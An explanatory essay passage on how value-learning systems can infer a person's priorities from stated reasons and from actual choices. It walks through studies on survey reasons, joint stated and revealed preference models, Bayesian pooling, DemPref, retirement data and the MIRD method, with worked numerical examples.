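Method TB uses reasons only to break ties. A participant who gives the six policies 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points scores 100 for cost-effectiveness, 90 for nature and landscape, 80 each for leadership and cooperation, and 70 for self-determination. If any of the participant's reasons mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, TB ranks cooperation above leadership.

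Method MO checks for conflicts between the reasons a participant gives for different policies. Suppose a participant supports a leading role for the municipality (30 points) because of leadership, and supports letting inhabitants do it themselves (40 points) because of self-determination. The starting table links both values to both policies. MO removes each value's link to the policy the participant didn't use it to explain. Leadership loses 40 points and self-determination loses 30, so both end up with 40. Cost-effectiveness, nature and cooperation keep their scores of 100, 90 and 80, even though the participant never mentioned them. MO thus lowers the scores of values that people write about and leaves the others unchanged.

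The researchers also tested a combined method, which applies MO, then MC and finally TB.

### Comparing the methods with human judges

Two evaluators who knew the survey read the points and reasons of a sample of participants. For each participant, they compared up to four pairs of values and said whether one value was more important to that person or the two were equal, or answered "I don't know". The researchers dropped the "I don't know" answers, which left 766 of 1,047 judgments, and checked how often each method agreed with the evaluators.

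Liscio and colleagues report that where both evaluators gave the same answer, the combined method matched it 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Reasons alone did nearly as well, and MC also beat choices alone. MO did slightly worse than choices alone, perhaps because it penalizes the values people mention.

The evaluators read the reasons before judging, so methods that use the reasons had an advantage. If a participant writes that the municipality should take charge, a reader will probably infer that leadership matters to that person, and an algorithm that counts mentions of leadership will probably give the same result. Their agreement is evidence that the algorithm interprets reasons much as people do, but weaker evidence that the participant really puts leadership first. Liscio and colleagues accept that asking the participants themselves would be the most effective check.

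The two evaluators also gave the same answer in only 122 (45%) of the 269 comparisons they both judged. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.247. If two informed readers of the same points and reasons differ this much about someone's values, the reasons leave much about those values unclear. Dropping the disputed comparisons probably also favored methods that rely on reasons, since the evaluators were more likely to agree when a participant had written clearly.

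We can infer little about overall accuracy from the figure of 2.64, because the researchers drew the pairs from rankings on which the methods differed. Suppose two methods rank seven of a participant's ten pairs of values the same way and get all seven right. If the first method gets two of the remaining three right and the second gets one, the first is twice as accurate on the disputed pairs, but over all ten pairs it gets nine right and the second gets eight.

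The ratio of 2.64 also means that choices alone matched the evaluators in at most 38% of cases (1 / 2.64), even if the combined method matched them every time. Random guessing among three answers would match a third of the time. Part of the problem was the starting table, which put cost-effectiveness first or tied for first in every ranking derived from choices.

More generally, the table recorded only whether a value was relevant to a policy. Participants mentioned leadership 349 times and self-determination 35 times when explaining their support for a leading role for the municipality, but the two values counted equally in the table. An analyst could instead split each policy's points in proportion to the mentions. Leadership would then get 58% of this policy's points, because it accounts for 349 of the 604 mentions of the five values in reasons for the policy. The following ranks come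 from applying each table to the average number of points participants gave each policy.

| Value | Rank with the yes-or-no table | Rank with the proportional table | Average rank from reasons alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nature and landscape | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Leadership | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Self-determination | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The rank correlation with the ranking from reasons rises from −0.1 to 0.9. Some of this increase is expected because the proportional table comes from participants' reasons, and a better average ranking may not mean better rankings for individuals. Still, the increase suggests that choices alone did badly partly because the original table was crude.

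A small change to the table may also have affected the main result. In 2022, Siebert and colleagues reported a ratio of 3.31 from the same number of judgments. Their table counted cooperation as relevant to large-scale energy generation at a few sites, although only 17 reasons for that policy mentioned it, below their threshold of 20. Liscio and colleagues corrected this entry in the later version and reported a ratio of 2.64, but they don't explain the difference.

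Reasons alone and the combined method matched the evaluators' judgments about equally well, but they produced different value rankings. On average, leadership ranked first using reasons alone and fourth using the combined method. Agreement with the evaluators is therefore too coarse a test to show which ranking is better.

The analysis also covered only five values. These account for 2,098 of the 4,433 times the annotators marked a value, so it left out more than half of what participants had appealed to. Someone who justified a policy only by fairness or trust counted as having mentioned no value.

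The study's biggest limitation as evidence on whether to trust statements or behavior is that dividing points is itself close to making a statement. Participants didn't have to pay for the policies they supported or live under them the next day. Because the study compares two kinds of survey answers, it can't show whether Ines's reasons are a better guide to her values than how she spends her evenings.

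### Checking the most inconsistent participants first

Liscio and colleagues wanted software to find the values in people's reasons so that the method could work in large consultations. They trained a Dutch language model to do this and tested a strategy for choosing which reasons people should label for it. The strategy picks the participants whose points and reasons produce the most different value rankings, on the theory that large conflicts may come from large mistakes by the model.

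The researchers measure the difference by comparing the two rankings pair by pair. A pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the rankings put it in opposite orders, and 1 if only one ranking has a tie. Five values make ten pairs, so the maximum distance is 20. For the participant who gave leadership as the only reason, the distance between the rankings from C and M is 12. Three reversed pairs add 6, and the six pairs that the single reason leaves tied add another 6.

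Half of this participant's apparent inconsistency therefore comes from writing so little. Likewise, in the experiment, the strategy tended to select people who gave fewer reasons than average.

The researchers started with labels for 10% of the participants and added 39 more participants in each round. They compared their strategy with picking participants at random and with picking the reasons the language model was least sure about. The model and the value rankings based on its labels improved at about the same rate under all three strategies. With about 15% of the data, picking uncertain reasons gave slightly worse rankings than the other two, but the difference was too small to support a firm conclusion.

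The researchers didn't contact the participants during this test. They simulated each person confirming or correcting the software's reading by taking the correct labels from the existing annotations. The lack of a clear gain is therefore evidence about how to train software to read reasons, but it has little bearing on whether people would resolve conflicts in their own values if someone pointed them out.

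### Reasons that people make up afterwards

A more basic objection is that people often decide first and find reasons later. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their choices and tend to explain them with plausible theories instead. In one of their studies, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had influenced them, nearly all denied it.

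In 2001, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a similar argument about morality. He proposed that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason afterward to defend them. If he is right, the reasons people give may show which arguments they find presentable, but little about what led to their judgments.

The stockings study is an extreme case, because shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair. Someone choosing between a wind farm and a lower energy bill has reasons, and may report them correctly. The plausible theories people use to explain their choices are also sometimes true. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence shows that people can sincerely give false explanations, but it doesn't show that most explanations of important decisions are false.

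The energy survey gave participants an opportunity to rationalize, since they wrote their reasons after dividing their points. Many of the reasons also resemble the policy descriptions. Of 458 mentions of leadership, 349 (76%) explain support for the policy that the survey described as the municipality taking the lead. Of 391 mentions of self-determination, 305 (78%) explain support for the policy under which inhabitants do it themselves. People who care about self-determination would choose that policy and mention that value, but people who chose it for some other reason and then took their explanation from its description would mention the value too.

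Liscio and colleagues reply to Haidt that they are studying valuing as a process of deliberation, rather than trying to model how individuals make moral decisions. Their aim is to support public participation and make its results more legitimate, and the reply is reasonable for that purpose. A municipality has to justify its energy policy to residents, so it helps to know which justifications residents are willing to give in public, whatever first drew them to a policy. A resident who thinks of a reason only after choosing a policy may also come to accept that reason and judge the next proposal by it.

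The reply is less helpful for a system that manages one person's calendar. Suppose Ines says she works late because her colleagues depend on her. If she actually stays because she dreads going home to an empty apartment, a system that relies on her explanation might try to reduce her colleagues' demands, and she would find other reasons to stay. That explanation is useful to the system only if it is roughly true, or at least something she would stand by after thinking about it.

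Asking for reasons before a decision would avoid some of this problem. If Ines explains on Monday why she wants Tuesday evening free, she can't be making excuses for how she spent it. But she gives up nothing by answering on Monday, and people tend to say they would pay or do more than they do when the choice is real.

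## The case for estimating one ranking from both sources

What Ines says on Monday about her free evening and what she does on Tuesday are both evidence of her priorities. A value-learning system can use both, treating them as imperfect readings of one set of priorities and giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.

Scientists combine measurements in this way. Suppose one thermometer reads 20 degrees and another reads 23, and the second's errors have twice the variance. The best estimate gives the first thermometer twice the weight, for a result of 21 degrees. This works only if the errors are random and independent. If both thermometers hang above a radiator, any weighted average of their readings will be too high.

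### A scale for stated answers

Transport economists often have to forecast demand for services that don't exist yet. In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada predict how changes in service would affect the share of travelers who take the train. They point out that records of actual trips contain no information about preferences for services that nobody can use. Surveys can provide that information. In *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*, Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999) jointly modeled the cars that Californian households owned and the households' stated choices among gasoline, electric, methanol and natural gas vehicles.

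The standard way to combine the two kinds of data goes back to Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*. The analyst writes the utility of each option as a weighted sum V of its features, such as time and cost. The weights are the same for real choices and stated answers, because they describe the same person's tastes. Only the amount of noise differs. Real choices follow the noisily rational formula with utility V, and stated answers follow it with

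V_SP = μV,

where SP stands for stated preference and μ (mu) is the scale parameter. It equals the rationality parameter of the answers divided by that of the choices. If μ is below 1, the answers are noisier than the choices; if it is above 1, they are less noisy.

As in the driver example, an analyst with one source can estimate only the product of the rationality parameter and the weights. With a second source that shares the weights, the analyst can fix the parameter for real choices at 1 and estimate μ by comparing the two sources.

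Suppose commuters' real choices between train and car imply a weight of 0.1 for each minute saved and 0.4 for each dollar saved, while their stated answers alone imply 0.05 and 0.2. A μ of 0.5 accounts for both differences. Both sets of weights imply that a minute is worth 25 cents, or $15 an hour, because μ cancels out of the ratio between the weights. If the stated weights were 0.05 and 0.4, no single μ would fit, and the analyst would have reason to doubt that the two sources reflect the same tastes.

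*Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson, 2026) cites Bhat and Castelar for the finding that joint models produce biased estimates when they leave out μ and so ignore the difference in scale.

### Noise and lean

The scale parameter corrects for answers that are more or less random than choices, but not for answers that are biased toward one option. Suppose the commuters also like to say they would take the train because it sounds responsible, and this adds 1 to the train's utility in every stated answer. The table shows the percentage who choose the train, with μ still at 0.5.

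| Train compared with car | Real choices | Stated answers with noise only | Stated answers with noise and lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes faster, $3 more | 69% | 60% | 80% |
| Same time, $2 more | 31% | 40% | 65% |

Noise moves both percentages toward 50 but does not change which side has the majority. The lean turns a minority of 31% into a majority of 65%, which no positive μ can do.

An analyst who saw only the faster train would think the answers were more reliable than the choices, because a μ of 1.75 turns 69% into 80%. In fact, the answers are noisier than the choices and also slanted.

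The remedy is to give the train its own constant c in the stated answers, so that its advantage over the car becomes μV + c, where V is now the difference in utility. The analyst can then recover μ = 0.5 and c = 1 from both rows of the table. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa explicitly allow for biases in stated data as well as random errors. But estimating the constant requires real choices that involve the same option, and a new service has none. The constant also has to be the same for every question. If people exaggerate how much they care about sustainability, the bias grows with the amount of fuel at stake, and the two sources no longer share the same weights.

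Alsaleh and colleagues applied joint estimation to data from 100 people in Toronto and Montréal. A phone app recorded about 80,000 trips between October 2024 and November 2025, and participants also answered about 622 hypothetical questions about changing how they travel. Using a mixed logit model, which lets the weights vary between people, the researchers estimated that immigrants in the sample would pay about a third as much as Canadian-born participants to save the same amount of travel time. Their models correctly predicted between 80% and 82% of choices in data they had held back for testing.

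The stated-preference questions let the researchers include e-mobility services that did not appear in the recorded trips. They found that people did not inherently disfavor these services and weighed them against other ways of traveling on features such as time and cost. Because this finding comes only from answers to those questions, general enthusiasm for new services could have contributed to it.

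The accuracy figure is good evidence that the models predict everyday travel, but it is little evidence of how valuable the stated answers are. The app recorded roughly 130 trips for each hypothetical question. In a joint estimate every observation counts, so the larger source can dominate even if each of its observations is less informative. For example, someone who takes the same bus every morning adds hundreds of trips to the data without making a new decision each time.

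### Bayesian pooling

Robotics researchers combine statements and behavior with Bayes' rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice among options. The designer lists the options, matches each one to robot behavior, and assumes that the person tends to pick those with higher reward. In a stated comparison, the options are the two trajectories being compared. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have shown. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot learns that stopping was better than continuing.

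General statements fit the same scheme. Jeon and colleagues treat a designer's written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, since a designer is more likely to write one that produces good behavior in the situations used for training, though it may fail in others. A system could similarly assume that Ines put benevolence first on her questionnaire with certain situations in mind, and that working late may not have been one of them.

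For a reward function r and observed choices c₁ to cₙ, the pooled likelihood is

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r).

Each factor uses the noisily rational formula from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to the reward of the robot behavior that each option corresponds to. Each source has its own rationality parameter, β. The system multiplies this likelihood by its prior probability for r and rescales the results to sum to 1. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for options that fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

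Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the observations are independent once r is known. The designer also has to list the options the person actually had. If Ines could not leave work early, a system that assumes she could will read too much into her staying.

### Three statements against four choices

Suppose Ines tells her phone's assistant three times that she puts privacy above convenience. On four other occasions, she lets an app track her location to avoid typing an address. The system initially assigns equal probability to two rankings, one with privacy first and one with convenience first. Under either ranking, the option that serves the higher-ranked value is better by one unit of utility.

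Let b_s be the rationality parameter for statements and b_d the one for what she does. If privacy comes first, she states a preference for it with probability exp(b_s) / (1 + exp(b_s)). If convenience comes first, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(b_s)). Each statement in favor of privacy therefore multiplies the odds by exp(b_s), and each choice in favor of convenience divides them by exp(b_d). The odds that privacy comes first are

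exp(3b_s − 4b_d).

| b_s | b_d | Odds for privacy | Probability that privacy comes first | Probability with ten times as many statements and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |

A statement matches the true ranking 73% of the time if b_s is 1 and 82% of the time if b_s is 1.5. A designer who can't distinguish these two levels of reliability therefore can't tell which ranking is more likely. More data of the same kind makes this worse, because the system then assigns almost all the probability to one ranking or the other depending on a small difference in the assumed b_s.

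The parameters b_s and b_d therefore determine how much the system trusts each source. It ignores what Ines says if b_s is zero and what she does if b_d is zero. When both are positive, the estimated ranking agrees with her statements if b_s is more than four-thirds of b_d. One advantage of pooling over an unstated habit of trusting one source is that the designer has to state this assumption as a number that other people can examine. But someone still has to justify the number, and it is hard to learn from the same conflicting data it is supposed to reconcile.

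The number of observations matters just as much. If Ines allowed tracking once and then tapped the same button out of habit, her four choices are closer to one observation. If we count them as one and keep both parameters at 1, the odds that privacy comes first become exp(3 − 1), or 7.4, and the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.88.

The calculation also assumes a single ranking, so it can't account for the possibility that Ines cares more about privacy with some apps than with others. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. Pooling statements and choices does not prevent this if the models of both are wrong.

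### Demonstrations first, then questions

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, tested pooling the two sources in simulations and on a robot arm. Their method, DemPref, first uses demonstrations to roughly estimate the weights in a person's reward function. The person then picks the better trajectory from each of a series of pairs, and DemPref uses these choices to refine the estimate.

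A demonstration covers a whole sequence of actions, while the answer to a comparison between two options carries at most one bit of information. But people often demonstrate badly. In his thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) attributes this partly to the difficulty of steering a robot remotely and to people's cognitive limitations, and treats comparisons as the more reliable source.

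DemPref builds this judgment into its parameters. In most experiments, the rationality parameter was 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. The researchers raised the demonstration value to 0.2 when they used a simulated demonstration free of human error. They set these values themselves rather than estimating them from the person's behavior.

A low parameter helps against clumsy steering, but it protects less against a consistent bias. Fifty identical demonstrations with a parameter of 0.02 shift DemPref's belief as much as one demonstration with a parameter of 1. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they do themselves. With enough recordings of someone's driving, DemPref will therefore conclude that the person wants an aggressive car.

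The simulations covered a driving task, a lunar lander and a robot arm. Each simulated person had known weights, so the researchers could measure how closely the learned weights matched them. One demonstration and ten comparisons gave DemPref the same accuracy as 30 comparisons alone in the driving task, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm.

Additional demonstrations were less useful. Three demonstrations worked better than one for the lander, but for the driving task they did so only during the first ten or so comparisons. For the arm, three worked worse than one, though still better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and the researchers explain that several poor ones made the system more confident in the wrong weights. Even at 0.02, the parameter was evidently too high for demonstrations of that quality.

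The researchers then asked 15 people to train a physical robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations alone, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They steered the arm with a keyboard, which many found difficult. Participants judged that the arm did the task better in new settings when it had been trained with both sources, and they preferred that system for future use. They did not rate it as significantly easier to use, and some complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each comparison.

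The robots trained on demonstrations alone often failed to reach for the goal. In several cases the system had given too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, so when the obstacle was closer than in training, staying away from it outweighed reaching the goal. The weights learned from the simulated drivers in Shanghai had a similar problem. A few well-chosen comparisons can separate motives that a demonstration doesn't distinguish.

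Choosing them well means taking the person's limits into account. If a robot doesn't know whether someone wants to merge into traffic at 20 or 30 miles an hour, it could split the range by asking about 24.9 and 25.1, but nobody could answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues select the question that maximizes

(robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's expected uncertainty about the answer).

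This favors questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily. In tests, participants found such questions easier than those from an earlier method that ignored the person's uncertainty.

The researchers also proved that, under their model, collecting demonstrations before choosing questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order, because the robot can ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear. The benefit was consistent but small in their simulations. Jeon and colleagues had a robot choose which kind of feedback to request, and it did best when it asked for demonstrations early and comparisons later.

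These experiments are good evidence that pooling makes learning more efficient when both sources express the same goal, but weak evidence about conflicts like Ines's. The researchers told participants what the arm should do, so errors in the demonstrations came from poor control rather than from people acting against their values. Participants also judged the trained robots by saying which they preferred, and this may have favored a method trained partly on stated preferences.

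### Using statements to sort people

The methods above treat a stated answer as a noisy version of a choice. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) instead uses stated answers to find out which people are alike. Suppose one job seeker reports a 90% chance of accepting a job whatever the wage, and another reports 90% for a high wage and 10% for a low one. Both may exaggerate how willing they are to work, but their answers still show that the second is more sensitive to pay.

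This helps when people in different circumstances differed beforehand, a common problem in interpreting behavior. Méango and colleagues study how poor health affects whether older Americans work. Of the people who reported fair or poor health in 2018, 15% were already out of work in 2016, compared with 7% of those who reported better health. A simple comparison of the two groups in 2018 would partly measure this earlier difference.

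Let D be 1 if a person is out of work and 0 otherwise, X the person's health, and P the probabilities the person stated in advance for different states of health. The share of people who would be out of work if everyone had health x is

μ(x) = ∫ E[D | X = x, P = p] dF_P(p).

This μ(x) is unrelated to the scale parameter μ. To calculate it, the analyst groups people who gave the same answers p and, within each group, finds the share of people with health x who are out of work. The analyst then averages these shares, weighting each group by its size in the whole population.

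Suppose the answers reveal two equally common types of worker.

| Type | In poor health | Out of work when in good health | Out of work when in poor health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to work | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Loosely attached | 20% | 25% | 45% |

In this population, 35% of people in poor health are out of work, compared with 14% of those in good health, a gap of about 21 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because loosely attached workers are more often in poor health. Weighting the two types of worker equally gives 30% for poor health and 15% for good health, so the effect of poor health is 15 points. The calculation uses workers' stated chances of stopping work only to tell the types apart, so doubling every answer would not change the result as long as the answers still separated the types.

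The method assumes that the same hidden traits drive both the report and the decision. These traits must also account for any link between people's health and how they would act in a given state of health, and people with different traits must give different answers. This last condition would fail if someone with little taste for work gave the same answers as an enthusiast in order to look good. Such a bias does more damage here than general exaggeration because it puts different people in the same group. Each set of answers must also occur among people in every state of health, so that people who gave the same answers can be compared across states of health.

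### Matched and unmatched data

Matched data contain both the answers and the later decisions of the same people, so the analyst can apply the formula directly. Often, though, the answers are in one dataset and the decisions in another, with no way to link individuals. Researchers may even want this separation, since answering a survey can affect what people do.

With unmatched data, nobody knows whether the people who stopped working are the ones who said they would, so the formula gives a range. In one of Méango and colleagues' simulations, choices alone put the share who would retire in one state of health between 0.29 and 0.79. Adding unmatched answers and using gender, which both datasets record, narrows the range to between 0.41 and 0.74. It narrows further, to between 0.64 and 0.72, if we also assume that people who state a higher chance of retiring are substantially more likely to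 retire, and that a certain background variable does not directly affect the decision.

Rough answers are a problem even when the data match. If people say only that their chance lies in a bracket, such as 80% to 100%, their answers generally narrow the range no further than choices alone would, unless everyone in that bracket with the given health status makes the same decision. To narrow it further in other cases, the analyst needs more assumptions about how answers relate to health and decisions.

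### Poor health and retirement

The retirement data come from the Health and Retirement Study, which surveys about 20,000 Americans every two years. In 2016, some participants under 65 stated their chance of working two years later, both if their health were good and if it were poor. The 2018 survey recorded their actual health and whether they worked. Méango and colleagues studied people aged 50 to 65 who had a job or were looking for one in 2016. The combined estimate uses the 879 of them with the necessary answers and outcomes. The table gives the estimated percentage-point increase in the chance of being out of work when health is poor.

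| Age | Stated answers | Actual choices | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65 | 24.2 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| 50–59 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 16.3 |
| 60–65 | 24.9 | 10.8 | 11.6 |

The answers overstate the effect of poor health if taken at face value. The combined estimates are close to the estimates from actual choices, which adjust for gender but not for hidden traits. For the full sample, the combined estimate has a standard error of 4.2 points and a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 22 points, which excludes the figure from people's answers. For people aged 60 to 65, the interval runs from about −6 to 30 points, so the data can't show whether their answers were wrong.

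The error in the answers was larger for poor health than for good health. On average, people put their chance of being out of work in good health at 14.3%, close to the 15.2% estimated from choices. For poor health they put it at 38.5%, compared with 31.0%. This error was not simple noise, because a scale parameter would move both figures toward 50% or both away from it, and so could not correct the figure for poor health while leaving the one for good health almost unchanged.

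The researchers conclude that hypothetical bias (the gap between what people say they would do and what they do) matters more in these data than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy workers. They add that this conclusion depends on the answers reflecting those differences, and that the similarity of the two estimates doesn't prove that the answers do. The answers may be too coarse for that. At least half the respondents put their chance of working in good health at 100%, though answers about poor health varied more. Losing a job might also lead people to describe their health as worse.

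When the researchers analyzed the same data as if they could not link individuals, the 95% confidence region for the effect ran from about 4 to 23 points. The answers were still useful without those links, but the result was less precise.

A value-learning system could use this method to separate a person's inclinations from their circumstances. Suppose an analyst has questionnaires from many office workers, along with records of when they went home and whether their managers expected them to stay late. The analyst could estimate how often workers who answer like Ines go home on time when their managers don't mind. That would be better evidence of her inclinations than nine late evenings under a demanding manager. But the analyst would still be forecasting her behavior from other workers' behavior, using statements only to choose which workers to compare her with. If those workers stay late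 out of habit even when they are free to leave, the forecast will include the habit, whether or not they approve of it.

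## The case for leaving a conflict open and asking again

Ines could say whether she approves of her late evenings, but nobody has asked her. On the fourth view, a system that finds a sharp conflict between what someone says and what they do should trust neither until the person has considered the conflict. In the meantime, it should avoid actions that are hard to undo.

Supporters of this view disagree about why the conflict should stay open. Some assume that Ines has a settled ranking of her values but argue that the data can't show what it is, while others doubt that she has such a ranking.

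### How a sharp conflict misleads the calculation

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants healthy avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from language might infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from behavior might infer with high confidence that she prefers cake. Alice may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to cake in moments of weakness. Either way, at least one system's confident inference is wrong, so its model of how Alice speaks or acts must also be wrong.

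Bayesian pooling, which multiplies the likelihoods, can make matters worse. Suppose Alice asks for toast on five occasions and takes cake on five others. A system considers three possibilities: she strongly prefers toast, she strongly prefers cake, or she doesn't mind. If she has a strong preference, the system expects 99% of her statements and choices to match it. If she doesn't mind, it expects an even split.

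| Possibility | Probability of the five statements | Probability of the five choices | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers toast | 0.95 | 0.0000000001 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Strongly prefers cake | 0.0000000001 | 0.95 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Doesn't mind | 0.03 | 0.03 | about 0.001 |

If all three possibilities were equally likely at the start, the system is now almost certain that Alice doesn't mind, although neither source suggests this. That possibility is ahead by a factor of about ten million only because the other two fit the evidence so badly. The system would also have no reason to ask her, since someone who doesn't mind will be happy with either option.

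A better model of Alice's biases would help, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a perfect model is very hard to get. They instead look for a method that becomes less certain when the sources conflict.

### Choosing among four flights

In their second example, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest one, which the assistant represents as a weight of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings favor cheap flights, which gives weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The table shows how the four available flights score.

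| Flight | Stated weights (−1, −9) | Revealed weights (−9, −1) | Average weights (−5, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −50 |

Alice's statement implies that she would pay $9 to save an hour, and her bookings imply about 11 cents. Any of the four flights could be right for someone between these extremes. The $1 flight is best if an hour is worth less than 25 cents to her, the $2 flight from there up to $1.33, the $6 flight up to $3, and the $9 flight above that. Averaging the weights values an hour at $1 and selects the $2 flight, which is not the best choice under either her statement or her bookings.

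If the assistant has to book immediately and thinks each source is equally likely to be right, the $2 flight has the best expected score, −35. But if Alice can first say which source is right, the assistant will book a flight that scores −18 in either case. Her answer is therefore worth 17 points on average. An assistant that had kept only the average weights would value asking at zero, because a single set of weights leaves nothing to find out.

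### What the system should remain unsure about

Krasheninnikov and colleagues represent the conflict as a probability distribution over reward functions, and they set out four things the distribution should do.

The assistant should allow for the possibility that each weight could come from either source. Alice's statement might be right about hours and her bookings right about cost, which would make both weights −9. The assistant should also include tradeoffs that fall between the ones the two sources imply, so that it considers all four flights and checks with Alice before booking.

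When both sources lead to the same behavior, most of the distribution should lead to it too. If both imply that a household robot should wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't need to ask about soap. The behaviors that the two sources recommend should also come up about equally often, so that one doesn't dominate just because its reward function uses larger numbers.

These aims can conflict. The more a system relies on agreement between its sources, the less likely it is to detect that both are wrong.

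### Mixing behavior instead of weights

The proposed method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates one agent that follows the stated reward function and another that follows the revealed one. It mixes their trajectories in a random proportion, then runs inverse reinforcement learning on the mixture as if a single person had produced it. Each run yields one possible reward function, and repeating the process with new proportions builds up the distribution.

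Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that an agent following any of these reward functions will produce, on average, a mixture of the two original agents' results, provided it chooses with the same rationality parameter. If both original agents always use soap, so will this one. Judged by what the person really wants, it also can't do worse on average than the worse of the two original agents.

The guarantee applies only to behavior in the setting where the system learned, and the reward functions can be strange. Suppose the mixture contains equal numbers of $1 and $9 flights and almost none of the two flights in between. We wouldn't expect anyone who dislikes both spending and flying time to choose this way, because one of the middle flights would always suit them better than one of the extremes. Inverse reinforcement learning can reproduce the pattern only by giving cost and hours positive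 weights, as if Alice enjoyed paying more and flying longer, and those weights would be a terrible basis for choosing next month's flights.

A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents whose weights combine the two sources feature by feature. An agent with weights of −9 and −9, for example, takes the $2 flight. The researchers recommend this variant when it is important for the distribution to include the person's true reward function, such as when a system has to act in a new setting. But the variant is less decisive when both sources support the same choice.

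### Acting before the answer arrives

A system can't put everything off until it has learned what someone wants. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that people would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how they wanted their walls painted before it would bake a cake. They therefore have the agent pursue what looks best while avoiding steps that would rule out other goals. It picks the action a with the highest value of

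Q(a) − λ × average loss(a).

As before, Q(a) is the expected total reward from action a. The average loss is how much action a reduces the reward the agent could still obtain, compared with doing nothing, averaged over the reward functions in the distribution. The number λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose Alice is equally likely to want cake or toast, and there is only enough flour for one. The one she wants is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and λ is 1. Baking the cake has an expected reward of 0.5, but there is a 50% chance that she wants toast and that baking the cake destroys an opportunity worth 1. Its score is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Both recipes need dough, so making it rules out neither and scores about 0.5. The agent therefore makes the dough and then waits.

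The researchers tested seven ways of combining reward functions in a simulated kitchen like this one, where the agent could also turn flour directly into pasta. In one test, the first source gave cake a reward of 3, the second gave toast a reward of 3, and both gave pasta a reward of 1. MIRD led the agent to make dough, because pasta was not the best option under either source's rewards. MIRD-IF led it to leave the flour untouched, because pasta would be best if both 3s were mistakes. The better result depends on the kind of error the designer expects. Adding the two reward functions led the agent to make cake or toast immediately.

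Too much doubt also caused problems. When both sources favored cake, the agent baked one under six of the methods. The seventh method treated each source as the true weights plus random error, and its estimate of the weight on cake was 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71. That left a 22% chance that Alice disliked cake, which was enough to stop the agent from baking.

In a further test, the researchers made one source's reward for toast larger than the other's reward for cake. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor toast just because its reward was larger, though they sometimes led the agent to do nothing.

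These tests show that an agent can make progress without settling a conflict, at least in a tiny kitchen with known rules. They don't show whether asking would resolve the conflict, because the simulated agents never asked questions. The researchers name active questioning as the main task for future work.

### When choosing and pricing disagree

Asking Alice will reveal her ranking only if she has one. Some of the best-known evidence that people may not comes from gambling experiments.

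In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. From each pair, the students chose the bet they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone with a single ranking should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

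Random error can't explain this. The researchers considered a model in which a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p and makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the results, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, but it can never exceed 0.25. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where reversals should be equally common in both directions. But students chose the safer bet and put a higher price on the riskier one in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. Pooling the two sources while allowing only for different amounts of noise in each would fail here in the same way.

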